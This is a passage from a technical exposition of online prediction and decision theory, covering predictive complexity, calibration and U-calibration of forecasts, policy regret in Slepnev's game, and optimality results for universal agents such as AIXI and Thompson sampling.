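Kalnishkan proves that a game of this kind has no predictive complexity, even with an allowance that grows more slowly than T. For calling bits, the rivals are again the two constant callers, one that always calls 0 and one that always calls 1. The average of their two losses after T bits is always T/2, so a predictive complexity K could exceed T/2 by at most the allowance.

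But in every round K must rise by at least 1 for one of the two bits. An opponent who always picks that bit makes K at least T after T rounds. The allowance would have to be at least T/2, which is 5,000 over 10,000 rounds.

The general proof takes any two forecasts whose connecting line leaves the region of superpredictions. It replaces the two constant callers with two rivals, one that always makes the first forecast and one that always makes the second. The opponent keeps K above a point just outside the region, while matching the rivals would require K to stay near a point on the line. The gap between those requirements grows in proportion to T.

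These results rule out more than the earlier argument about deterministic players did, because they also cover superloss processes, which may add unnecessary loss and needn't correspond to a computable strategy. A multiplicative guarantee is still possible. By the method in Kalnishkan's thesis, the factor for outright calls is twice the factor for absolute loss, or about 2.05 at η = 0.1. This factor can approach 2 but get no closer to 1, so it doesn't meet Slepnev's condition.

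### The criterion for two outcomes

In 1998 mixability was known to be sufficient for a game to have predictive complexity, but Kalnishkan's 2002 thesis still listed its necessity as an open problem. Also in 2002, Kalnishkan and Vyugin published the first proof that some games with a convex region have no predictive complexity. Their proof applies where the curvature of the boundary vanishes in a non-trivial way.

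Kalnishkan, Vovk and Vyugin settled the question for games with two outcomes in 2004. *How Many Strings Are Easy to Predict?* (Kalnishkan, Vovk and Vyugin, 2005) states their result that, under certain computability assumptions, such a game has a predictive complexity exactly when it is mixable. This answers Slepnev's question for additive constants if we take "a class of players" to mean the superloss processes of a game.

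The constant grows without limit as a mixable game approaches absolute loss. Suppose the loss is the distance between the forecast and the bit, raised to a power. Kalnishkan's formula for the largest η gives these constants for a rival of weight 2⁻²⁰:

| Power | Constant |
|---|---|
| 2 (squared error) | 6.9 |
| 1.5 | 14.7 |
| 1.1 | 71 |
| 1.01 | 695 |
| 1 (absolute loss) | none |

A game can therefore meet the criterion and still have a guarantee that is useless for a short contest. At a power of 1.01, a bound of 695 is uninformative for the first 695 rounds, because no player can lose more than 1 per round.

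The criterion doesn't settle which weaker guarantees are possible in games with unlimited losses. In one example from the thesis, a forecast is any positive number t, and the loss is t after a 0 and 1/t after a 1. The loss curve extends to infinity in two directions, like the curve for log loss, but the largest permitted η falls towards zero in both. The game isn't mixable, and no finite multiplicative factor works at any learning rate. The proof of the √T bound doesn't apply either, because the term it adds depends on the largest possible loss. Kalnishkan's survey leaves open whether convex games with unlimited losses have a predictive complexity in general, although the mixable ones do. It also leaves open how small the allowance can be in most bounded games that aren't mixable.

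### How much a best process can predict

On most strings, even the best process does little better than a constant forecast. With squared error, a player who always forecasts 1/2 loses n/4 over n rounds. The theorem in Kalnishkan and colleagues implies that a superloss process starting from 0 can beat that loss by m or more on at most a fraction e^(−2m) of the strings of length n. For m = 10, that is about two strings in a billion. For log loss, the fraction is 2⁻ᵐ, or about one in a thousand when m is 10 bits.

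The proof treats e^(2 × lead) as a bettor's money, which starts at 1. If the bits are fair coin tosses, the bets are at fair odds, so the expected amount never rises. The chance that the lead ever reaches m is therefore at most e^(−2m).

Sterkenburg raises a different problem, which is that on some sequences the best process does far better than any method people could use. There are sequences on which every computable predictor has a log loss of at least t bits after t rounds, apart from a constant, while M loses at most about 3 log₂ t bits plus a constant. After a million rounds, ignoring the constants, that is at least a million bits compared with at most about 60. Predictive complexity is therefore a poor measure of how hard a sequence is for computable predictors. The regret bounds are unaffected, because they only limit how much worse the best process can do than other predictors.

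## One forecast for every bounded payoff

Suppose a weather forecaster publishes one probability of rain each morning. Many readers act on it, each with a different bounded payoff that the forecaster doesn't know. Hedge and the squared-error method don't solve this problem, because each weights strategies by their losses in one known game.

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) studies whether one forecast can give every reader low regret on every sequence. Each reader trusts the forecast and takes the action that would be best if it were correct. Regret is measured against a rival who announces the same probability every day, the share of rainy days in the whole sequence. A forecaster who randomises can keep every reader's regret to the order of √T over T days, but no deterministic forecaster can.

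### Decisions as scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a loss to each combination of forecast and outcome. It is proper if people minimise their expected loss by stating the probability they believe. Log loss and squared error are proper, but absolute loss is not. Under absolute loss, someone who believes rain has probability 0.7 does best by announcing a probability of 1.

Every decision problem gives a proper scoring rule if we define a forecast's loss as what the reader loses by acting on it. If rain has probability p, the action chosen for p has the lowest expected loss, so no other forecast does better. Conversely, Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, turn any proper scoring rule into a decision problem in which the action is to name a probability. Serving every reader with bounded payoffs therefore means having low regret under every bounded proper scoring rule.

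The simplest readers choose between two actions by comparing the forecast with a threshold v. For example, a reader might take an umbrella when the forecast probability of rain exceeds v. Suppose the loss is v for carrying an unnecessary umbrella, 1 − v for getting wet, and zero for the other two outcomes. If the probability of rain is v, both actions have the same expected loss. The graph of the lowest possible expected loss against the probability of rain consists of two straight lines that meet in a peak at v. Kleinberg and colleagues call such scoring rules V-shaped, although the V is upside down.

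Readers with more actions have more thresholds. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that every bounded proper scoring rule is a weighted sum of V-shaped rules, apart from a term that doesn't affect regret. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the weights add up to at most 2. A forecaster who keeps every threshold reader's regret below 100 therefore keeps every other reader's regret below 200.

### A forecast that serves one reader and fails another

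Suppose it rains on 500 days out of 1,000. The forecaster announces a 25% chance of rain on 500 days, of which 175 are rainy, and a 75% chance on the other 500, of which 325 are rainy. One reader takes an umbrella when the forecast is above 50%, and another when it is above 30%. Both take it only on the 75% days, so both get wet 175 times and carry an unnecessary umbrella 175 times.

| Total loss | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.3 |
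|---|---|---|
| Published forecasts | 175 | 175 |
| Constant forecast of 50% | 250 | 150 |
| Regret | −75 | 25 |

With the constant forecast, the second reader would have taken an umbrella every day, which is better because this reader loses 0.7 by getting wet and only 0.3 by carrying an unnecessary umbrella.

Standard scores don't reveal the problem, because the published forecasts beat the constant forecast on both total squared error (237.5, compared with 250) and log loss (about 970 bits, compared with 1,000). Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no bounded proper scoring rule is a sufficient test on its own. For each rule, they construct forecasts that do as well as the constant forecast under that rule but lower some other reader's payoff by a fixed amount per day.

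### Calibration

The second reader does badly because it rains on 35% of the days with a 25% forecast. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 25% of the days with a 25% forecast, on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast, and so on.

To measure calibration error, we compare the actual and predicted numbers of rainy days for each announced probability, and add up the differences, ignoring their signs. In the example, the forecaster predicted 125 rainy days among the 25% days, but there were 175, and predicted 375 among the 75% days, but there were 325. The calibration error is 50 + 50 = 100. If the forecaster had announced 35% and 65%, the error would have been zero, and the second reader would have taken an umbrella every day and lost only 150.

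If losses lie between 0 and 1, no reader's regret can exceed twice the calibration error. On days that share a forecast, acting on the forecast probability instead of the actual frequency raises the reader's average loss by at most twice the gap between the two. But a forecast can be perfectly calibrated without being informative, like the constant forecast of 50% in the example.

### Why calibration requires randomness

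In 1985 David Oakes and Philip Dawid each proved that every deterministic forecaster is miscalibrated on some sequence. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) gives the construction. The next bit is 1 if the forecast is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise, so every bit is at least 0.5 away from its forecast. The errors can't cancel, because rounds with the same forecast all have the same outcome, so the calibration error after T rounds is at least T/2. A reader with threshold 0.5 also chooses wrongly in every round.

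Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can keep the expected calibration error to the order of T^(2/3), even against an opponent who knows the method and all past forecasts. The opponent must choose each bit without seeing the current forecast.

Eric Dai and Maxwell Fishelson describe Sergiu Hart's proof of this result in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (2026). In the first step, the forecaster knows the probability that the opponent will choose a 1, rounds it to one of m evenly spaced values, and announces the rounded value. Over T rounds, rounding adds an error of about T/m, and chance adds about √(mT). With 100 values and a million rounds, each error is about 10,000, or T^(2/3). The minimax theorem of game theory then gives a randomised method that does equally well when the forecaster doesn't know the opponent's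 probabilities.

Vladimir Vovk and Glenn Shafer extended the result from calibration to any countable set of well-behaved statistical tests. In their game, a sceptic bets against the forecasts at the odds they imply and never goes into debt. The forecaster can randomise so that the sceptic doesn't become infinitely rich.

Kosoy's forecaster didn't need to toss a coin because the gamblers' bets varied continuously with the forecast, but a sceptic's bets may jump. Suppose a sceptic bets on 1 when the forecast is below 0.5 and on 0 otherwise, winning or losing the distance between the forecast and the bit. No single forecast rules out a gain for the sceptic. But a forecaster who tosses a fair coin to choose between 0.499 and 0.5 limits the sceptic's expected gain to 0.0005, whichever bit appears.

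The remaining gain is half the distance between the two forecasts, so the forecaster can shrink it only by using more precise numbers. V'yugin proves that if the forecaster always draws from values at least Δ apart, an opponent can repeatedly bring the average error, either for forecasts above 0.5 or for the rest, to at least about 0.25Δ. For forecasts in whole percentages, that is an error of 2,500 per million rounds. Vovk and Shafer's result therefore requires forecasts whose precision increases without limit.

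### Low regret for every reader at once

Kleinberg and colleagues define the U-calibration error as the regret of the bounded reader who does worst. Their method, ForecastHedge, draws each forecast from a distribution that makes every threshold reader behave as if they were running Hedge with two strategies, always taking an umbrella and never taking one. If a is the share of 1s among the t bits so far, the probability of a forecast at or below v is

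1/(1 + e^(−2ηt(v − a))), with η = 1/√T.

This probability increases with v, so one distribution works for all thresholds. Suppose T is 10,000 and 40% of the bits so far are 1s. A reader with threshold 0.5 leaves the umbrella at home with probability 55% after 100 bits and 99.3% after 2,500. The expected regret of the worst reader is of order √T, the same rate readers could achieve by running Hedge on their own payoffs.

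*Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration* (Frongillo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that ForecastHedge does worse than necessary under squared error. If every bit is 0, it forecasts a 1 with certainty in at least 12% of the early rounds on average, for a total loss of at least about 12 units over 10,000 rounds. Forecasting the running average of past bits would have almost no loss. Frongillo and colleagues forecast this average plus random noise of about 1/√t in round t. The noise shrinks fast enough to keep squared-error regret on the order of log T, but is large enough to keep every bounded reader's regret on the order of √T.

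Two months later, *Dirichlet Follow-the-Leader Closes the Gap in Simultaneous Multiclass U-Calibration* (Dewasurendra, 2026) introduced a simpler method. It gives every past bit a fresh random weight and forecasts the weighted share of 1s. Over 10,000 rounds, each reader's expected regret is at most about 283 if their losses lie between 0 and 1, and at most about 26 for squared error. Unlike the bound for ForecastHedge, these limits don't cover the expected regret of whichever reader turns out worst after the random draws.

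### Reinterpreting the forecasts

Doing at least as well as a constant forecast is a weak guarantee. Hu and Wu give an example in which half the days are rainy, and the forecaster announces 75% on every rainy day and 25% on every dry one. Every reader does at least as well as with a constant 50% forecast, so the U-calibration error is zero. But a reader with threshold 0.2 takes an umbrella every day and loses 100 over 1,000 days. Had they known that 25% always meant a dry day, they would have lost nothing.

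Hu and Wu's calibration decision loss is the most any reader with bounded payoffs could have gained by replacing each forecast with the actual frequency on the days when it appeared. It is zero only for calibrated forecasts. It also equals the largest swap regret of any such reader. A reader's swap regret is the most they could have gained from a rule such as "whenever I left the umbrella at home, take it instead."

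Kleinberg and colleagues see a clear need for low swap regret when a strategic opponent controls the outcome, but no obvious need when the outcome is the weather. Hu and Wu's example suggests that low swap regret can matter for weather forecasts too, at least for people who don't learn for themselves what the forecasts mean.

Hu and Wu keep the expected total decision loss to the order of √T × log T. Their method does the following in each round:

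1. It rounds forecasts to about √T/log T possible values and assigns each value two imaginary bettors, one who profits if that forecast is too high and one who profits if it is too low.
2. It weights the bettors by a method similar to Hedge.
3. It draws a forecast from a distribution that limits the bettors' weighted expected profit to 1/T, whichever bit appears.

If the forecaster uses a value n times, its accumulated error is then of order √n, apart from logarithmic factors and rounding.

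Errors of this size can add up to a large calibration error while harming each reader only slightly. Suppose a forecaster uses each of 100 forecast values 100 times, and the actual frequency always differs from the forecast by 0.1. The calibration error is 1,000. A reader with threshold 0.5 loses only when the forecast and the actual frequency lie on opposite sides of 0.5, which can happen for about 20 of the values. This reader therefore loses at most about 100 in total.

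The decision loss is difficult to measure from data. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) consider perfectly calibrated forecasts drawn uniformly between 1/3 and 2/3. Every forecast in a finite sample is different, so in hindsight a reader could replace each one with the bit that followed. The true loss is zero, but this replacement makes the measured loss at least 1/9 per round at any sample size. Bairaktari and colleagues avoid this by having readers round the forecasts before acting, and give a measure that is reliable for those readers.

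### What makes full calibration harder

Calibration error can rise sharply when forecasts barely change. If half of T bits are 1s, a constant forecast of 0.5 has no calibration error. If the forecaster changes each forecast by a different tiny amount, each forecast is compared with a single bit instead of the average of all T, and the error rises to about T/2. A reader whose decision depends only on whether the forecast is above 0.3 would make the same decisions in both cases.

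Foster and Vohra's exponent of 2/3 remained the best known for more than two decades, until Yuval Dagan and colleagues reduced it by an unspecified amount in 2025. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (2026) gave a computationally efficient method with an exponent below 2/3. In October 2026 Dai and Fishelson gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, about 0.663. Dagan and colleagues had also proved that no method can achieve an exponent below about 0.544. For a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, exponents of 0.663 and 0.544 give errors of about 9,500 and 1,800.

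Smooth calibration error groups nearby forecasts together, so small changes to the forecasts have little effect on it. Ji and Gu (2026) prove in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* that its best possible rate is √T. Fair coin tosses don't force an error this large, because the forecaster can cancel past errors by slightly adjusting later forecasts. Ji and Gu's opponent instead makes the next bit more likely to be a 1 if there have been more 1s than forecast. To cancel the excess, the forecaster must then announce an even higher probability. As a result, forecasts above 1/2 tend to be too high and forecasts below 1/2 too low, which is also a calibration error.

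| Quantity | Best known growth over T rounds | Requires randomising |
|---|---|---|
| Regret of the worst reader against a constant forecast | √T | yes |
| Calibration decision loss | between √T and √T × log T | yes |
| Calibration error | between T^0.544 and T^0.663 | yes |
| Smooth calibration error | √T | no |

The logarithm in the second row matters in shorter games. Ignoring constant factors, √T × log T exceeds T^0.663 until T reaches about 50 million.

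Smooth calibration doesn't protect readers with sharp thresholds. On M's contradicting sequence, M's forecasts approach 1/2 and about half the bits are 1s, so M's smooth calibration error peaks at only about 1,200 around the millionth round. But its calibration error is at least 500,000, and a reader with threshold 0.5 chooses wrongly in every round.

Full calibration becomes much harder when the outcome is not a single bit. *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses* (2026) cites proofs that in high dimensions the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially as the permitted average error shrinks. For two-dimensional outcomes, *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues, 2026) gives a method that keeps the swap regret of every reader with k actions to about √(kT) over T rounds, apart from logarithmic factors.

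### How M serves its readers

If the source is computable, Hutter's bound on expected regret holds for any bounded payoff, so the same forecast M can be used for all of them. Regret here is measured against a predictor that uses the source's exact probabilities, which is a much stronger benchmark than a constant forecast.

On the contradicting sequence, M's forecasts work badly only for readers whose thresholds are close to 1/2. If the fair coin again has weight 2⁻¹⁰, the forecasts stay close enough to 1/2 that at most 17 of them are 0.3 or below. A reader with threshold 0.3 therefore takes an umbrella in all remaining rounds.

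But each computable threshold has its own harmful sequence. For a threshold of 0.3, the next bit is 0 when M's probability of a 1 is above 0.3, and 1 otherwise. In every round, M's log loss in bits is then at least that of a forecaster who always announces 0.3. By the argument used for the contradicting sequence, M's forecasts approach 0.3 and about 30% of the bits are 1s. The reader always chooses wrongly and loses an average of 0.42 per round, while a reader who always took an umbrella would lose 0.21.

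Randomised forecasters avoid these failures, but the U-calibration results compare them only with constant forecasts. Other work allows stronger rivals. *Fast Rates for Swap-Agnostic Learning of Proper Losses* (2026) compares the forecaster with rules that use additional information available before each round, but its online results generally assume a finite class of rules. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) bounds each reader's regret against a set of rival policies. Its conditions ensure that expected losses under the forecasts are close to actual losses, both for the reader and for the rival policies.

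Vovk and Shafer's method extends this idea to all computable rivals. If the forecast were correct, the reader's action would have an expected loss no higher than a rival's. The reader's total loss can therefore greatly exceed the rival's only if the bits keep deviating from the forecasts in the rival's favour, and a bettor could profit from those deviations.

We can give a small budget to one such bettor for each pair of a computable reader and a computable rival. There are only countably many pairs, so one sceptic can place all the bets, and the forecaster can randomise to keep the sceptic's total expected profit close to zero. If a bettor has a share w of the budget and stakes up to a fraction ε of its capital in each round, a threshold reader's expected regret against that rival is at most about

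ln(1/w)/ε + εT.

This bound has the same form as Hedge's. For w = 2⁻²⁰ and T = 10,000, it is about 745 with the best choice of ε. Hedge's bound for a single known payoff was 263 mistakes, or about 132 in this reader's units if the threshold is 0.5. The guarantee holds on every sequence, but only for one pair at a time and on average over the forecaster's random draws.

No program can carry out this method for all computable rivals, for the same reason that no program can run Hedge over all of them. But a program can approximate the method as closely as desired for any finite list of readers and rivals.

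## When an early move fixes all later payoffs

All the guarantees given so far for bounded games assume that a round's payoff depends only on the player's action in that round. Christiano included this condition when he proposed Hedge in 2011, and Slepnev replied with a game that shows why it matters.

In the first round, the player picks x, which is either 1 or −1. The world then picks y, also 1 or −1. Every later round pays x × y dollars, whatever the player does. The player may choose x at random, and the world knows the probabilities but not the result of the draw.

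If the player picks 1 with probability p, the expected payoff in each later round is (2p − 1) × y. The world sets y to −1 if p is at least 1/2 and to 1 otherwise, so the expected payoff is never above zero. But a rival who picks the same number as the world earns a dollar in every later round. For p = 0.7, the player loses 40 cents per round on average, and expected regret grows by $1.40 per round. The player does best with p = 1/2, but the expected regret is still $1,000 after 1,000 later rounds.

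Hedge tosses a new coin in every round, so most of its luck averages out. Here a single toss decides the payoffs in all 1,000 rounds, so the player finishes them either $1,000 up or $1,000 down.

### Two ways to score a rival

When players predict bits, we can score a rival that nobody followed by comparing its predictions with the actual bits. In Slepnev's game, however, a rival's winnings depend on the x it would have picked in the first round.

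Suppose the player picked −1 and y is 1. Hedge could credit the rival strategy that picks 1 with the dollar per round it would now be earning. Hedge would soon put nearly all its weight on that rival, but copying it from round two onwards doesn't change x. Alternatively, Hedge could score each strategy by what its current move would earn in the present situation. Every strategy then loses a dollar per round, so their relative weights don't change.

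Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, distinguish two kinds of regret, both equal to the player's total loss minus a rival's. Standard regret uses the loss the rival's move would have had in each round after the player's actual earlier moves. Policy regret uses the loss the rival would have had if it had played from the start. The two are equal if the opponent doesn't react to the player's moves.

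Arora and colleagues use a game nearly the same as Slepnev's to prove that no player can keep policy regret low against every opponent. The opponent targets one move, and a player who makes that move first loses 1 in every later round. A player who starts with any other move loses nothing in later rounds. With two possible moves, the opponent can target one that the player makes first with probability at least 1/2. The player's expected loss over 1,000 later rounds is then at least 500, while a rival who always makes the other move loses nothing. The player's standard regret is zero, because no later move would have changed the loss.

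A player can even lower its standard regret by raising the losses assigned to its rivals. Suppose one move always causes a loss of 1 in the next round, whatever the player does then. A player who keeps repeating this move loses 1 per round, but standard regret assigns every rival the same loss. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) concludes that standard regret has no natural interpretation against an opponent who adapts.

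This qualifies Hedge's guarantee against an opponent who sees its past calls. The bound compares Hedge with a rival on the bits that appeared, but the opponent might have chosen other bits if the rival had been playing. M's contradicting sequence avoids this problem because it is the same whichever predictor plays.

### Hutter's condition on actions

Hutter's loss bounds also explicitly require that actions not influence the source. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* notes that the umbrella example meets this requirement if we ignore the butterfly effect.

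Without this condition, the bound he applied to the dice game fails. Suppose a mixture gives weight 1/2 to each value of y, and in each later round the player loses 1 if x and y differ and nothing if they match. A player who knows y has no loss, so L = 0, and D is at most ln 2. The bound of 2D would limit regret to about 1.4, but a player who picks the wrong x loses 1 in every later round.

After a single payoff, the player knows y and can predict every later payoff with certainty. The player still does badly because the only decision that mattered came before that payoff.

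### Why betting capital is different

Past bets affect every later round of the capital-betting game too, because they determine how much a player can stake. A player that loses half its capital in the first round will always have half of what it would have had without the loss, if it bets the same fractions of its capital afterward. The dollar gap between the two amounts can grow without limit, and M's guarantee limits only their ratio.

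The guarantee also depends on totals never going below zero, so that a failed rival can lose at most its share of M's first dollar. In Slepnev's game, the wrong choice of x leads to debts that cancel the winnings from the right one.

Suppose we add a dollar to every later payoff, so that a round pays $2 if x and y match and nothing otherwise. A player who chooses x by tossing a fair coin now expects a dollar per round, so their expected payoff is guaranteed to be within a factor of two of the better rival's. But their expected regret is still a dollar per round, because the rival receives the extra dollar too.

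### Opponents with short memories

Arora and colleagues also prove a positive result for opponents who react only to the current move and the m moves before it. A fee for switching moves is an example with m = 1. The player repeats each move for a block of τ rounds and treats the block as one round of an ordinary low-regret algorithm. After the first m rounds of a block, the current move and the m moves before it are identical, so the losses are the same as if the player had always made that move.

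If the ordinary algorithm's standard regret over J rounds is at most R(J), the policy regret over T rounds against any constant move is at most

τ × R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

For example, suppose R(J) = √J and m = 1. Over a million rounds with blocks of 100, the bound is 10,000 + 10,000 + 100 = 20,100, compared with 1,000 for standard regret. In general, a bound of order √T becomes one of order T^(2/3). The bound doesn't help in Slepnev's game, where every payoff depends on the first round, however long ago it was.

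*Defensive Universal Learning with Experts* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) applies expert advice to all computable strategies in games where the player's moves influence the opponent. The learner does almost as well as any computable strategy "in a certain sense", though it converges very slowly. This can't mean that it has low policy regret in every game, because Slepnev's game rules that out.

### AIXI and bad priors

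A universal agent faces the general version of this problem. In each round it chooses an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. Hutter's agent AIXI, introduced in 2000, replaces M's forecasters with environments, which are rules that give the probabilities of observations and rewards after each action. It chooses actions to maximise its expected total reward under the mixture, with later rewards counting for less. A strategy's value is the discounted total, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

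By definition, no agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under AIXI's own prior. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that this doesn't mean AIXI gets the highest reward in every environment.

The choice of prior matters much more here than in prediction. Changing the universal machine changes M's total log loss by at most a constant, but AIXI has no comparable guarantee. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any computable strategy π and any positive number ε, some universal mixture makes AIXI follow π as long as π's expected future value under an ordinary universal mixture stays above ε.

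To construct the bad prior, Leike and Hutter start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. After the first deviation, ν gives zero reward forever. The new mixture gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2.

While the agent obeys π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. For ε = 0.01, ν keeps about 99% of the total weight. Deviating from π then has an expected value of at most 0.0099, so AIXI obeys whenever obeying is worth more than 0.01.

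In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the policy π predicts only every third bit correctly. AIXI follows π and gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction if it maximizes only the next reward, because future punishment then doesn't affect its choices.

The new mixture predicts almost as well as ξ. It gives every string at least 0.005 times the probability that ξ does, so its total log loss is at most about 7.6 bits higher. But an agent using it can lose a large part of its reward in every round.

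Leike and Hutter consider such priors unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory way to identify a natural universal machine. We could require short translations to and from a reference machine, but we would still have to choose the reference machine.

They also prove that every strategy is Pareto-optimal among the computable environments, so Pareto-optimality doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other agent. The proof resembles a delayed version of Slepnev's game. Suppose a second strategy is never worse than the first and sometimes better. At some point the two must choose different actions after the same history. An environment can reproduce that history, then give a payoff of 1 forever if the agent takes the first strategy's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The second strategy does worse in that environment, which contradicts the assumption.

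### Environments that allow recovery

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) prove a positive theorem for environments where an agent can recover from mistakes, in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. They compare two agents. One plays optimally from the start, and the other plays as badly as possible until round t and optimally after that. An environment is recoverable if the difference between the agents' expected future values approaches zero as t grows. Slepnev's game is not recoverable, because this difference never shrinks.

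A Thompson sampling agent draws an environment from its current weights every so often and follows the best strategy for that environment until the next draw. If the true environment is recoverable and belongs to the countable class in the mixture, the agent's expected regret per round tends to zero, under mild conditions on the discounting. This is policy regret, measured against the best strategy for the true environment.

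The proof first shows that the environments the agent is likely to draw increasingly agree with the true one about the results of its actions. The agent's expected value therefore approaches the highest value achievable from its current history. Recoverability then ensures that this value is nearly as high as the agent could expect if it had made no mistakes.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and exploration can sacrifice a lot of payoff even when every mistake is reversible. Suppose a safe action always yields 0.999, one of 100 other actions yields 1, and the other 99 yield nothing. Over 100 rounds, always choosing the safe action loses only 0.1 in total compared with always choosing the best one. Thompson sampling tries about 50 actions that yield nothing, on average, before it finds the best one, so it loses about 50.

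Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, prove that a single strategy can achieve the best long-run average reward in every environment of a countable class if recovery from bad actions is fast enough. Roughly, the reward lost in later rounds because of k bad actions must be a vanishing fraction of k as k grows. Sequence prediction meets this condition because a player who discovers the source can immediately start predicting well.

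An example shows why slow recovery isn't enough. Action A always pays 1. In one environment, action B never pays. Each of the other environments requires the agent to choose A a different minimum number of times. Once the agent has done that, B pays 2 after the agent has chosen it more times in a row than it has ever chosen A. After 1,000 rounds of A, a test of B therefore takes more than 1,000 rounds, and if B never pays, the agent's average reward drops below 1/2. If the agent keeps testing B, its average falls this low again and again. If it stops testing, it misses the higher reward in some other environment.

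### Optimal only from now on

Many results about universal agents measure value only from the situation the agent has already reached. In Slepnev's game, all actions pay the same after the first round, so every strategy counts as optimal from then on, including one that picked the wrong x. Leike and colleagues warn about this and add that an agent that is optimal in this sense must explore every trap in case it contains "hidden treasure".

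*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) considers an agent whose value converges to the best available with probability 1, in an environment that doesn't offer near-maximal rewards forever. It shows that every conceivable event, including the agent's own destruction, eventually happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent.

According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, researchers once conjectured that AIXI's value converges in this way. The conjecture fails for bad priors, though extra exploration can help. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) construct an agent that predicts its own future rewards without a model of the environment. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction and occasionally acts at random. With probability 1, its value eventually stays within ε of the best available from its current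 history. Kim and Lee cite a proof that no deterministic agent can guarantee this for any ε below 1/4. For ε = 0.1 and a discount of 10% per round, Kim and Lee's theorem allows random exploration in at most one round in 1,000.

Their theorem requires the agent's mixture to contain the true probabilities of the agent's future rewards, and those probabilities depend on the mixture itself. Kim and Lee meet this requirement with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The agent never stops taking random actions, so if a single wrong action can trigger a trap and the trap remains reachable, the agent will eventually trigger it.

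In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), the agent can consult a mentor and apply what it learns to similar situations. Under standard assumptions, its regret and its number of requests for help both grow more slowly than the number of rounds, even though some mistakes are irreversible. In Slepnev's game, if y were fixed in advance, a mentor who knew y could tell the agent the right move in a single answer.
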